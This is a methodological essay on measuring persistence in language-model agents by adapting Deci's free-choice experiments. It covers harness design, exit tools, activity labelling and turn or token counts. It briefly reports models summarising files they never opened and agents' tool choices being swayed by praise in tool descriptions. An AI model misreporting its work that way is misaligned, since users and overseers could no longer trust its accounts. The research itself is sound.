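# Measuring persistence in language models across samples, turns and re-prompts

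## The free-choice period in psychology and its translation to language models

Intrinsic motivation is the motivation to do something out of interest or enjoyment, without pay or orders. Psychologists cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from what people report and do. Since the early 1970s, their standard behavioural measure has been persistence, meaning how long someone continues an activity once nobody is asking them to.

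Language models now carry out long chains of actions with little supervision. A tester can offer a model several things to do, assign it no task, and record what it keeps at. The resulting numbers look much like those from psychology experiments. How far they can be interpreted the same way depends on what the measure establishes in people and which of its conditions a language model can meet.

### Deci's puzzle experiment

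The social psychologist Edward Deci developed the method in experiments for his doctoral dissertation. In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), he called a person intrinsically motivated if that person "receives no apparent rewards except the activity itself". He asked what happens to that motivation when someone starts paying for the activity and then stops. The learning theories of the time predicted that the activity would increase with payment and then return to its old level. Deci expected it to fall below that level, because people who had been paid would come to see the money as their reason for doing it.

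Deci recruited 24 undergraduates for this experiment and divided them into two groups. They used the Soma puzzle, a set of pieces that fit together into many three-dimensional figures, to try to build figures shown in drawings. *Beyond Reinforcement*, by Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, describes the three sessions, which took place on different days. In the first, everyone worked on the puzzles and nobody mentioned money. In the second, the experimental group could earn $1 for each puzzle solved, while the control group worked unpaid and didn't know about the payment. In the third, the experimenter told the experimental group that the budget had covered only one paid session, so everyone again worked unpaid.

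In the middle of each session, the experimenter made an excuse to leave the room for eight minutes. Participants could go on with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else they chose. They thought nobody was watching, but an observer recorded how many seconds they spent on the puzzles. This break is the free-choice period, and Deci used the recorded time to measure intrinsic motivation. Ryan and colleagues list the conditions this measure depends on: participants are alone, think nobody is watching, may choose freely, have other things to do, and have no explicit incentive to carry on.

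As predicted, the paid group's time on the puzzle fell further from the first session to the third than the unpaid group's. Zviran's *Monetary Reward Damages Intrinsic Drive*, a summary on a company website, gives rounded averages. Both groups began at 3.5 to 4 minutes out of eight. The paid group rose to about 5 minutes in the session with money and dropped to between 2.5 and 3 in the last one. Zviran reports that the unpaid group's time held steady or rose a little, whereas Ryan and colleagues report a decline, though a smaller one than the paid group's. With so few participants, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. Ryan and colleagues concede that a journal would very likely reject the paper today, and they attribute its influence to its method and the ideas that came with it.

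Critics soon offered other explanations for the drop. Calder and Staw (1973), in *The Interaction of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, pointed out that the paid students had spent much more of their free time on the puzzle in the second session, so they may have been tired of it by the third. Losing a payment might also have its own effect. Deci had also asked the students to rate how interesting and enjoyable the puzzle was. Those ratings did not differ between the groups or across the sessions, although the behaviour did, and Calder and Staw complained that Deci passed over this mismatch.

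Deci's later experiments replaced the three-session design with a single working session. He randomly assigned people to different conditions and compared the groups in a free-choice period right after the session. Many laboratories adopted the method. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*. Rewards for merely engaging in an activity lowered later free-choice persistence by 0.40 standard deviations, but lowered self-reported interest by only 0.15. Other meta-analyses had reached quite different conclusions about rewards, and Lehtivuori (2023) re-examined the question using 142 laboratory experiments in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*. Tangible rewards reduced free-choice persistence by 0.39 standard deviations but had no compelling overall effect on self-reported interest.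 The undermining effect has therefore held up reasonably well in timed behaviour, but much less well in self-reports.

### Persistence without interest

Free-choice time and self-reported interest differ partly because people also persist for reasons other than interest. *Competitively Contingent Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Vansteenkiste and Deci, 2003) describes one such reason, ego-involvement, as a state in which a person's sense of worth depends on doing well. An ego-involved person may persist with great determination while feeling tense and pressured. *Control and information in the intrapersonal sphere* (Ryan, 1982) had earlier contrasted this state with task-involvement, an orientation towards the activity itself. In that study, 128 undergraduates received either an ego-involving or a task-involving induction, worked on hidden-figure puzzles, and then spent time alone with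 more puzzles and some magazines.

In 1991 Richard Ryan, Richard Koestner and Deci published three experiments that used this contrast to test the free-choice measure. In the first, participants heard that they had done well, and the ego-involved ones spent less free time on the activity than the task-involved ones. In the second, the feedback did not confirm success, and the ego-involved participants persisted longer. In both experiments the task-involved participants reported the interest, enjoyment and sense of choice that should accompany intrinsic motivation, and the ego-involved participants did not. The third experiment compared positive feedback with no feedback. Ego-involved participants again tended to stop sooner after praise and to keep going longer without feedback.

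The pattern makes sense if the ego-involved participants were trying to prove something about themselves and felt able to stop only once they had been praised. In the experiment with unconfirming feedback, a researcher who measured only time on the task would have judged them the more intrinsically motivated group. Vansteenkiste and Deci later found the same kind of persistence among people who had lost a competition, while the winners showed less of it and had more intrinsic motivation.

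For this reason psychologists pair the timing with a questionnaire, commonly the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)*, in which people rate statements such as "This activity was fun to do" from 1 to 7. It also covers perceived competence, pressure, effort and choice, but only the ratings of interest and enjoyment count as a measure of intrinsic motivation itself. According to its documentation, such self-reports often correlate with behaviour at around 0.4, which means either measure accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other. Its developers concluded from the 1991 experiments that researchers can be confident they have measured intrinsic motivation only if free-choice behaviour and reported interest correlate significantly. This check applies only to groups, since a single person's minutes and ratings cannot correlate. A language model can fill in the same questionnaire, but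 it is far less clear how informative its answers are.

### How a language model comes to act

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token that could come next. Sampling is the step that turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The program adds that token to the sequence, the model computes new scores, and so on until the response is complete. Temperature is a setting of the draw. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

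p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring tokens and a high one spreads them out. At any temperature above zero the same opening text can lead to different responses, and one unlikely token near the beginning can send everything after it in another direction.

The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Instructions, earlier messages, documents and the model's own output must all fit in it. Text that has dropped out of the window affects the next token only if something still in the window repeats or summarises it.

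A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it needs a harness, which is the program that calls the model, carries out its tool calls, keeps its history and decides when a run ends. A tool call is output in an agreed format that the harness treats as an instruction, for instance to open a file or search the web. The harness adds the result to the history and calls the model again with the longer text. A turn is one response from the model, including any tool call it makes. A re-prompt is any message, automatic or human, that calls the model again after it has responded, such as a person's question, a fixed line like "continue" or a tool's output. A run is the full sequence of turns and re-prompts from a fresh start to the end.

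In an invented example, a harness opens with a message that the model has no task and may use three tools, which open a puzzle, open a magazine article, or end the session. The model opens a puzzle in turn 1, tries solutions in turns 2 to 5, reads articles in turns 6 to 8, and ends the session in turn 9. These nine turns are one run. A stretch is an unbroken sequence of turns on one activity, so the run contains a stretch of five turns on puzzles and another of three turns on articles. The whole run is also a free-choice period, because the model has no task and can choose among several activities, including stopping.

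### What does not carry over

Deci measured time in seconds, which mean little for a language model because its output speed depends on the hardware and on how busy the provider's servers are. A harness can add timestamps to the history, but the model still has no experience of waiting. Idleness also has to be treated differently. A student who stared at the wall for three minutes of Deci's eight-minute break had three fewer minutes to spend on the puzzle. A model computes nothing between calls, so idleness takes up no part of the session unless the tester defines it as an activity, such as a turn without a tool call. The tester therefore has to count tokens, turns or tool calls instead of seconds, and has to decide where the session ends. Deci's break ended after 480 seconds whatever the student was doing. A harness imposes a similar limit in turns or tokens, and a stretch of activity still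 under way at that limit is right-censored, meaning the tester knows only that it lasted at least that long.

The students also carried on without anyone speaking to them, which a model cannot do. After each response, a model does nothing until the harness calls it again, and whatever the harness sends becomes part of the situation being tested. If the message is "keep going", the model may spend another turn on the puzzle only because it was told to. A bare tool result pushes the model less, but it still puts the puzzle at the end of the text that the model continues. Ryan and colleagues raise a milder form of this worry about people, who may feel during a break in the middle of an experiment that they still ought to perform. The problem is harder to remove with models because their developers train them to respond helpfully to messages, including messages like "do whatever you like".

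A student brings memory, mood and tiredness to the next minute, while a model brings the text in its context window from earlier in the run. Language models are very good at continuing patterns in text, and forty turns of puzzle-solving are also forty examples of what a turn looks like. A long run of puzzle-solving can therefore make more of it likely, for reasons that have little to do with the appeal of puzzles. The fatigue and satiation that Calder and Staw suspected also need translating. A model has no muscles or eyes to tire, but its fortieth turn follows a far longer text than its first, and that difference alone can alter its choices. Unlike Deci, the tester can use a harness to delete or shorten earlier turns, or to insert turns that the model never produced, and see whether the next choice changes.

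Because a student can't repeat the first session afresh, Deci needed an unpaid group to see how behavior changes over three sessions without payment, and later he needed random assignment to make his groups comparable. A tester can restart the same model from the same opening message a thousand times. As long as the harness clears any files and stored memories, nothing passes from one run to the next, and the runs differ only through sampling and small numerical variations in the computing hardware. But the results are less general than Deci's, because he tested 24 different people and 24 runs all sample the same model. However many runs a tester adds, they support conclusions only about that model, harness and opening message.

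### Three scales of persistence, and agreement among samples

The harness controls how much of its past a model can see, so "persistence" can mean three different things: persistence across samples, across turns or across re-prompts. Researchers have to specify which one they measured.

Within a run, the model can see its earlier work and has not been interrupted. The tester measures how long a stretch of work lasts.

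After an interruption, such as an unrelated request, the model is free to choose again, with its earlier work still in the history. The return rate is the share of interrupted runs in which the model goes back to the earlier activity. This rate alone is weak evidence of persistence, since the model may pick that activity most of the time anyway. Net return corrects for this by subtracting the rate at which the model chooses the same activity from the same options in fresh, uninterrupted runs.

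Resumption is when a model takes up an earlier activity again in a new context, where the earlier transcript is no longer visible. The earlier work can affect resumption only if something carries it over, such as a file of notes the model left.

Agreement among samples is the probability that two independent runs choose the same activity. If p_k is the share of runs that choose activity k, agreement equals Σ p_k². High agreement means that the model strongly favours one activity given the opening message. It does not show persistence, because independent runs share no history.

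Agreement between fresh runs does not measure persistence. Suppose that 70 per cent of fresh runs choose puzzles, 20 per cent choose articles and 10 per cent stop at once. Agreement is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Suppose also that every turn is an independent draw with the same odds. Stretches on puzzles would still last 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 turns, on average. After an interruption, 70 per cent of the runs that had been on puzzles would "return" to them, but this is the same share as in fresh runs, so the net return is zero. In a new context with no notes, 70 per cent would again "resume". A model could also combine low agreement with long stretches. If it picked its opening activity with equal odds from four and then stayed with it until the harness ended the run, agreement would be only 0.25, while every stretch would last as long as the limit allowed.

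## Setting up the free-choice period and labelling what the model does

To run his puzzle experiment, Deci had to furnish a room and find an excuse to leave it. Someone testing a language model instead prepares files, tools and an opening message, and each of these can lengthen or shorten the stretches that the tester wants to measure. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) describes a set-up that shows most of the difficulties. The study was about what language models do with vague instructions in public services, not about persistence, but most of its runs are free-choice periods. Kozachek and Srivastava are also open about the design's shortcomings.

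The experiment uses four simulated workplaces made of files: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a municipality's monitoring of its waterways. Each file tree holds records, procedures, notes on the people involved, a schedule and unfinished business such as a pending review. The model can list files, read a file, write one, add to one, create a directory, run Python code or finish. Three of the four opening instructions leave the choice open ("Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task."). The fourth asks for a short summary of the files and serves as a comparison. Each of the ten models went through every combination of workplace and instruction 15 times, with a different random seed each time, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each.

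The model read the workplace's records in 96.9% of the open-ended runs, but it produced an artifact, such as a report, or set itself a task in only 18.7%. With the explicit task, the model produced something in 86.0% of runs but read any of the records in only half, so models often summarised files they had not opened. In 80.3% of the open-ended runs the model wrote no file and carried on until the turn or time limit, so these runs would count as extremely persistent reading if persistence were measured by time alone.

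The ten models include GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and several small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B. All are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to what current models would do, but the design problems don't depend on the model.

### Which activities to offer

A free-choice period needs at least two activities that could each fill the whole run. The Soma pieces fit together into so many figures that a student could hardly run out of them in eight minutes. The four workplaces hold only nine to eleven files each beyond the introductory ones. A model that opens one file per turn has seen them all after about a dozen turns and can only reread them after that. If a stretch ends there, the files have run out, so the tester learns little about how long the model would have kept reading. The workplaces also lack a second activity like Deci's magazines, because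 all the files in a workplace belong to the same job.

*What can we learn from free exploration lab experiments?*, a set of notes on similar experiments with people, separates activity selection (which option someone picks) from activity investment (how much effort and persistence they put into it). Persistence is part of investment, but a model has to select an activity first, and its choice can depend on trivial features of the list. When Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered GPT-4.1 two identical tools, it correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini both favoured the first listing by 72 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings in only 21% of trials. Adding praise to a tool's description raised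 its share of selections by about 43 percentage points in the two GPT models.

Order mattered most in Wang's trials when the listings gave the model no other basis for choosing. With GPT-5.4-nano, the gap disappeared when only one of the tools covered the region or language that the request needed. A free-choice period has no request, so order may have an especially strong effect there. Longer menus may make the bias worse: in *Overwhelmed by Choice (2026)*, models' answers shifted towards the top of the list as the number of options grew. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades (2026)* reports little position bias in most models choosing songs from a randomly ordered list, and more in people. A tester therefore has to check for the bias with the particular model and menu.

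If a model always takes the first option and the menu order never changes, it will appear to persist with that option, staying on it for one long stretch and returning to it after every interruption. Net return corrects for this as long as the fresh runs see the same order, but stretch length has no such correction. *BiasBusters (2025)* addresses order effects by running each query once for every rotation of the list, so with five options, each appears once in every position. A tester can rotate the menu between runs in the same way and keep the descriptions plain and about equally long.

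Files that the tester did not intend as options can also steer the choice. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, a humorous paper about a real experiment, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered eleven AI agents a $5 payment card to spend as they liked. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, declined. The experimenters had started it in the folder that held their draft, so it added that the offer looked like material for a paper. A ChatGPT agent with access to a security researcher's stored profile gave the money to a digital rights group, but without the profile it chose Médecins Sans Frontières. These are single runs, but testers can easily guard against such effects by starting every run in a clean directory, with memory off, and listing everything the model can open.

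### Empty and furnished environments

Kozachek and Srivastava tested whether an empty environment, which seems to suggest nothing to the model, is a neutral choice. They could do this because Kozachek had already run the same ten models with the same four instructions in a nearly empty sandbox (a closed-off file area). Those 1,000 runs had a limit of 100 turns, so the comparison used only the first 50 turns of each.

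Overall, models produced something about as often in the empty sandbox (16.0% of open-ended runs) as in the workplaces (18.7%), and chance could explain the gap. The rates for individual models changed more, and in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 10.7% in the empty sandbox to 32.2% in the workplaces, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.3% to 33.9%.

The ranking of the models by production was largely the same in the empty sandbox, with a Spearman correlation of 0.79 (1 means the rankings are identical, and around 0 means they are unrelated). But six of the ten models produced nothing in the empty sandbox, so the correlation depends heavily on the three that led in both settings (Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4). It is weak evidence that production in an empty sandbox can be used to rank the other seven. Gemma 3 12B's zero doesn't reflect a choice, since 54.7% of its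 turns in the empty sandbox were not valid actions.

The ranking by reading did not carry over, with a correlation of only 0.19. Kozachek and Srivastava point out that the sandbox had just two files to read beyond the introductory ones. With so little to read, the test can't show which models would keep reading.

An environment with little in it also pushes models towards whatever is left. In the sandbox they spent 0.87 turns per run probing its limits, for instance by reasoning about blocked software, compared with 0.34 turns in the workplaces. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models from 2025 only a memory store and a way to message a human operator. In 11 of his 18 runs, the model focused on its own nature or thought processes. The set-up offered few other topics, and his opening message described the model's unusual situation at length, so this focus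 may not reflect a strong interest in the topic. Even an empty coding environment suggests coding. Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, reports an informal experiment in which coding agents given a clean computer and no goal wrote software every time.

For a persistence test, the furnished version is the better choice, provided the tester reports what it contains as part of the result. Running a second version with different contents shows how much the result depends on them.

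### Whether the environment changes by itself

In the four workplaces, nothing happens unless the model does it, so no colleague replies and no new file appears. Kozachek and Srivastava chose this so that they could attribute behaviour to the model. A report written at turn 30, for example, cannot be a reaction to an outside event at turn 29. In a live office, a model might drop the budget because an email arrived, and the length of its stretch on the budget would then reflect the timing of the email. A stream of budget news could also keep a model working on the budget when it would otherwise have stopped.

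As they acknowledge, models that act mainly in response to events will look passive in a static environment. This is acceptable for measuring persistence, because the question is what the model does when nothing requires a response. A tester who wants an interruption can add one at a chosen turn, with identical wording in every run.

The harness can also introduce events. Szeider's harness compared each of the model's reflections with earlier ones and sent the model advisory feedback when they became too similar. He added this feedback to encourage variety, and it was rarely triggered in his short runs. In a longer test of persistence it would be a serious flaw, because it would discourage the behaviour under study.

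### Stopping, waiting and asking

Deci's students could abandon the puzzle without taking up anything else. A model can do that only if the harness provides a way to. Szeider's harness did not, since it called the model again after each response and ended every run after exactly ten cycles. Because the tester sets the length of such a run, we can learn about the model only from how it divides the ten cycles among activities.

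How often a model leaves a conversation also depends on the form of the exit. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) compared three forms: a tool, a fixed phrase, and a question inserted by the harness about whether to leave. On continuations of real conversations, three open models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. With the question, the order of the two answers could strongly affect the model's choice, and an estimated 22% of the exits were false. The tool avoids both problems, but a model may forget it over a long context.

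A forgotten exit makes stretches look longer, while a question after every turn interrupts the activity and adds false endings. One compromise is to offer the exit as a tool and repeat the full list of actions with every tool result, so the exit stays visible without standing out. The exit's name also deserves thought, since "finish", the name used in the workplaces, suits someone who has been given a task better than someone who hasn't. Even when an instruction pointed them to the files, eight of the ten models used "finish" in fewer than 7% of runs.

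Waiting differs from stopping because a waiting model can still act later. The workplaces had no action for waiting, so a model with nothing to do had to take one of the seven actions, of which listing files is the least consequential. In a run that Kozachek and Srivastava describe as typical of Llama 3.1 8B, the model listed directories in 36 of its 50 turns. It may have been exploring, or listing may have been the closest it could get to doing nothing, and the record doesn't show which. Adding a "wait" action that always returns the same short line would distinguish the two.

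The most damaging gap in the seven available actions was that none let the model address a user. Kozachek and Srivastava list this as a limitation, because they had to record inaction when a model would have asked a question. There may be many such runs. Each action came with a free-text field for the model's thoughts, and in 32.4% of the open-ended runs the model wrote there that it needed an instruction. For GPT-4.1-mini the share was 62%. In the empty sandbox it was only 1.2% across all models, perhaps because a folder of pending reviews, unlike an empty one, suggests an assigned task. If a model reads for fifty turns while repeatedly noting that it has no instructions, the run is poor evidence of persistence in reading.

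If the model is given an "ask" action, someone has to answer. Szeider's models could message the operator and did so between 0.7 and 8.3 times per run on average, depending on the model. The operator kept the replies minimal, but they still had an influence. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro took up the topic of emergence, and the operator approved its definition and supplied examples when asked. The model spent much of the rest of the run applying the idea to itself. A fixed reply, such as one saying that nobody is available and there is no task, avoids this kind of encouragement. The tester can then count asking as its own activity and report separately on the runs in which the model never asked.

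How often a model asks questions also depends partly on the harness. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, tasks with missing or ambiguous information, and ran each model in four harnesses. Across the incomplete tasks, models asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The standard deviation was 7.4 points between harnesses and 3.9 between models. The other three harnesses gave similar rates, so a tester may see no effect of the harness unless the comparison includes an unusual one. These models had tasks to complete, so the rates in a free-choice period could be quite different.

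### How long a run may last

If the limit is too low, most runs reach it and the average stretch length mostly reflects the limit. At least 80.3% of the open-ended runs in the workplaces reached the limit, so the length of the final stretch in each is right-censored. A higher limit helps only if models eventually stop or switch. In one run, Mistral Small repeated the same actions for all 50 turns and had returned to the introductory file on the last turn, so another 50 might have added nothing. A few long pilot runs will show whether models eventually stop or switch.

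Kozachek and Srivastava also limited the time per run. This is riskier than limiting turns, because models differ greatly in speed. Sixty runs took under an hour with their fastest model and about eight hours with their slowest, which took roughly eight minutes per run. Any time limit short enough to end runs early would stop the slow models after fewer turns and make them look less persistent.

When two sets of runs have different turn limits, the tester can cut the longer runs to match the shorter ones, as Kozachek and Srivastava did with the sandbox runs. The tester can't extend a run afterwards, so it makes sense to start with a generous limit. Cutting runs is safe only if the model did not know the limit, since a model that expects 100 turns may plan for 100. A generous limit need not be expensive with models of this class, since all 2,400 runs together cost about $120.

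### Labelling by rules, people and models

Each turn needs a label before anyone can count stretches. Kozachek and Srivastava used fixed rules to assign every turn to one of nine behaviours, which they divided into 22 subcategories. Exploration accounted for 84.1% of the 93,594 turns, reflection for 6.2% and the creation of artifacts for 3.7%. Fixed rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they capture only the form of an action, not its content. Any use of the Python tool counts as code execution whatever the code does, and an empty file counts as an artifact just like a full report. To partly make up for this, Kozachek and Srivastava checked the contents of the files against the records. More than a third of the runs that produced any files produced only boilerplate, such as a file saying "hello world".

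To find out whether rules capture what a person would see, researchers ask several people to label the same turns and compute kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters when one label dominates. Two raters who assigned the nine labels at random, in the proportions found in the workplaces, would agree on about 71% of turns. For the empty-sandbox runs, four raters reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high, and a language model acting as judge reached an accuracy of 0.82.

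For the workplaces, seven practitioners with doctorates in information systems first applied the nine labels to 30 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same. On four labels, including exploration and reflection, people and model agreed with a kappa above 0.9. The practitioners then split the other five labels into nine finer questions and rated 289 runs. Agreement between people and model reached the target of 0.61 on seven of the nine, but was only 0.41 on how substantive a file was and 0.30 on system security. Pairs of people agreed even less with each other on those two questions (0.36 and 0.12), so the model judge was not the main problem. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, as Kozachek and Srivastava acknowledge, because they revised the categories on the same runs that they used to measure it. During that revision, kappa on one question rose from 0.50 to 0.63.

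So people and models can reliably tell reading from writing, but they have trouble judging whether the work has any substance. A model judge does even worse on a vague scale. In the lecture slides *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) reports asking six models to score one another's session histories, with 1 meaning "nothing here". Scores for the same history ranged from about 1 to 9 depending on the judge, and the correlation between judges was only 0.23. A sensible approach is to use rules to label whatever the tool call reveals, ask a model judge only narrow questions with definite answers, and have people check a sample of both.

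### How wide a category should be

The nine labels describe kinds of action, which is not enough to measure persistence. A model that reads the budget, writes a paragraph about it and then reads more of it changes label twice while working on the same thing. The tester therefore also has to label each turn by topic, and how broad the topic categories are can determine the result. The following run is an invented example.

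| Turns | What the model does | "Programming" | "Simulations" | "This simulator" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Writes a simulator of bird flocks | yes | yes | yes |
| 4–5 | Writes a simulator of road traffic | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | Fixes an error in the flock simulator | yes | yes | yes |
| 7–8 | Writes a script that sorts recipes | yes | no | no |
| 9–10 | Adds wind to the flock simulator | yes | yes | yes |
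| 11 | Reads a magazine article | no | no | no |
| 12 | Ends the session | no | no | no |
| | **Longest stretch** | **10 turns** | **6 turns** | **3 turns** |

If the category is "programming", the model worked steadily for ten turns and then moved on. If the category is "this simulator", the model never stayed for more than three turns at a time, and it left three times and went back twice. Both descriptions are correct, but narrower categories produce shorter stretches and reveal departures and returns that wider ones hide.

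Category width affects agreement among samples in the same way. Ou found that, over repeated fresh starts, Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do app. Agreement was perfect when the projects were labelled by theme. But Claude wrote its version sometimes in Python and occasionally in C or Go, so labels that included the programming language would have lowered agreement.

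A tester who decides how broad the categories are after reading the transcripts can get almost any score. Every run has a longest stretch, so a tester who names a category after that stretch will always find the model persistent. Szeider named his three patterns of behaviour after looking at the 18 runs, and reported that some models showed the same pattern in all three of their runs. All three GPT-5 runs count as "systematic production", for example, but one refined a series of artifacts and another built a system for managing personal knowledge, so narrower categories would have made the model look inconsistent.

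The remedy is to write the categories using pilot runs, freeze them and apply them to new runs. Wang did this in the study of tool descriptions, fixing the analysis on 11 subject areas before running three held-back ones. The effect of combining four kinds of praise held up in the new areas, but the effect of any single kind did not after correction for multiple tests. In a free-choice period, the tester can't list every project a model might invent but can fix a rule for recognising one, such as counting two turns as the same project if they change the same program. The rule should also cover whether a single turn of housekeeping, such as listing the files, ends a stretch of work on a project. If more than one breadth of category seems reasonable, the tester can choose two in advance and report both scores.

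## Counting tokens, turns and tool calls within one run

Once every turn has an activity label, the tester can calculate how much of a run went to each activity and how long the model stayed with it. The results for the same run can differ greatly depending on whether the tester counts tokens, turns or tool calls. All three counts have a serious weakness, because a model that keeps repeating one step can score higher than one that finishes its work and stops.

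### Five counts and a worked example

Suppose a run has N turns. For each turn t, a_t is its activity, w_t is the number of tokens the model generated, and c_t is the number of tool calls it made. The expression 1[a_t = k] equals 1 if the turn belongs to activity k and 0 if it doesn't. The five counts for activity k are:

- share of turns = Σ_t 1[a_t = k] / N
- share of tokens = Σ_t w_t · 1[a_t = k] / Σ_t w_t
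- tool calls on the activity = Σ_t c_t · 1[a_t = k]
- longest stretch = the largest number of consecutive turns with a_t = k
- turns until first departure = d − s, where s is the first turn on k and d is the first later turn on anything else

The following run is an invented example.

| Turns | What the model does | Tokens per turn | Tool calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Looks through the files | 1,200 | 1 |
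| 4–9 | Writes a simulator of bird flocks | 400 | 1 |
| 10–11 | Reads articles and comments on them | 1,200 | 1 |
| 12–20 | Works on the simulator again | 400 | 1 |

The model spends 15 of the 20 turns (75%) on the simulator, but only 50% of its tokens. The 15 simulator turns use 400 tokens each and the other 5 use 1,200 each, so both groups total 6,000. The simulator accounts for 15 tool calls. The model first leaves the simulator after 6 consecutive turns, when it opens an article in turn 10. Its longest stretch on the simulator is 9 turns, which is right-censored if a turn limit ended the run.

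Suppose that six of the simulator turns repeat earlier steps, such as running the same program again with the same result. New work on the simulator then fills 9 of the 20 turns (45%) and 30% of the tokens. If the six repeats are turns 15 to 20, the longest stretch of new work is 6 turns instead of 9.

The two shares ignore order. A model that broke off after every two or three turns could also spend 15 of 20 turns on the simulator, with no more than three in a row. The longest stretch depends on order, but it also tends to grow with the length of the run. If a model picks puzzles with a probability of 0.7 on every turn, regardless of what came before, its longest stretch on puzzles averages about 6 turns in a run of 20 and between 10 and 11 in a run of 100. About 17% of the 20-turn runs would contain a stretch of nine or more by chance. It therefore makes sense to compare longest stretches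 only between runs of equal length.

The number of turns until first departure mostly avoids this problem because it covers only the first stretch, but one stray turn can change it. If the model in the example had listed its files in turn 6, the count would have dropped from 6 to 2, while the longest stretch would still have been 9. Runs that never start the activity have no first departure, and the tester should report the number of such runs separately.

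### Verbosity, hidden reasoning and output limits

A token count favours activities that need a lot of writing. In the example, the simulator turns are short edits and commands while the turns on articles contain long comments, and this alone lowers the simulator's share from 75% to 50%. Reading adds few tokens, since a model may write only 30 to open a file of 5,000. Counting the file's tokens would credit the model with text it didn't write. Models also differ in how they split text into tokens and in how wordy they are, so shares are easier to compare between models than totals. Testing whether a high token count goes along with reported motivation requires comparing it with self-reports.

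Many current models also generate reasoning before they respond, and the tester often can't see it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude, customers receive only a summary of the reasoning, and many models return none by default, although the charge is the same either way. The tester can use the billed count instead, but some interfaces report it badly. *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a post on Google's developer forum, shows a response with 15 prompt tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 were presumably hidden reasoning, nearly eight times the listed output. On OpenAI's own interface, the output count already includes the reasoning, as a developer explains in the forum thread *OpenAI Agent SDK*. A tester who compares "output tokens" across providers may therefore be counting reasoning for one and not for another.

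Even a correct total can be hard to assign to an activity. The tester labels a turn by its visible action, but a model might spend 900 hidden tokens on the simulator and then open an article. The amount of reasoning also depends on the effort level. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* guide lists levels from "low", at which Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, to "max", at which it always reasons, with no limit on depth. Lowering the effort could therefore cut more tokens from easy activities than from hard ones, which would change each activity's share of the tokens even if the model did the same things. A study should use one effort level throughout and report it.

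A low limit on response length can also end a turn before the model has acted, because Claude's hidden reasoning counts toward the limit, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking* guide. In another forum thread, *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a developer reports similar cases with GPT-5. Some responses had used up to 128 tokens of reasoning and contained no visible text, and the field that should have explained why they were incomplete was empty. Such a turn has tokens but no action to label. The simplest protection is to set a high limit and count the responses that reach it.

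### Turns that exist because the harness calls again

If a harness ends the run at the first response without a tool call, a model that is no longer pursuing the puzzle, or never was, can stop by writing a closing remark. If the harness instead sends "continue" until turn 50, the same model will produce dozens more turns, and the tester has to decide what activity they count as.

Anthropic describes an extreme case in its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on the testing of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Testers sent the model the word "hi" over and over. For about seven turns it mostly remarked on the pattern. It then settled on an activity, often a serial story about a cast of animals, and developed it over 50 to 100 turns until its responses shrank to an emoji or two. This is a high turn count for one activity, but every turn was a response to another "hi", and the model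 often tried to get the user to write something else. The test shows that the model can keep up an activity of its own invention under constant prompting, but not how long it would have continued if it could have stopped.

A harness can also keep calling the model by mistake. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) study what they call infinite agentic loops, in which a program built around a language model keeps calling the model or its tools because nothing effectively limits the cycle. They searched the code of 6,549 such projects with an automatic tool and confirmed 68 of these failures in 47 projects. The model's responses contribute to the cycle, but so do the surrounding program and its stopping rules. Before attributing a very long run to the model, a tester should check which rule could have ended it.

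### Batches and retries of tool calls

Tool calls seem closer to actions than tokens or turns do, but the amount of work done in one call varies widely. Many models can also make several calls in one turn. If the model in the example had started ten simulations at once in turn 12, the number of simulator calls would have risen from 15 to 24 with no change in the number of turns. A model could also write one script that runs all ten, which would count as a single call. Counting calls therefore makes a model that works one step at a time look more persistent than one that combines its steps.

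Retries also inflate the count. If a tool fails four times before it works, the tester may record five calls for one action, so an unreliable tool can make its activity look attractive. Some harnesses repeat failed calls automatically without recording the retries in the model's history. The tester should log both what the model requested and what the harness sent, and count each successful action once, with retries in a separate column. When one turn contains calls for two activities, each call needs its own label.

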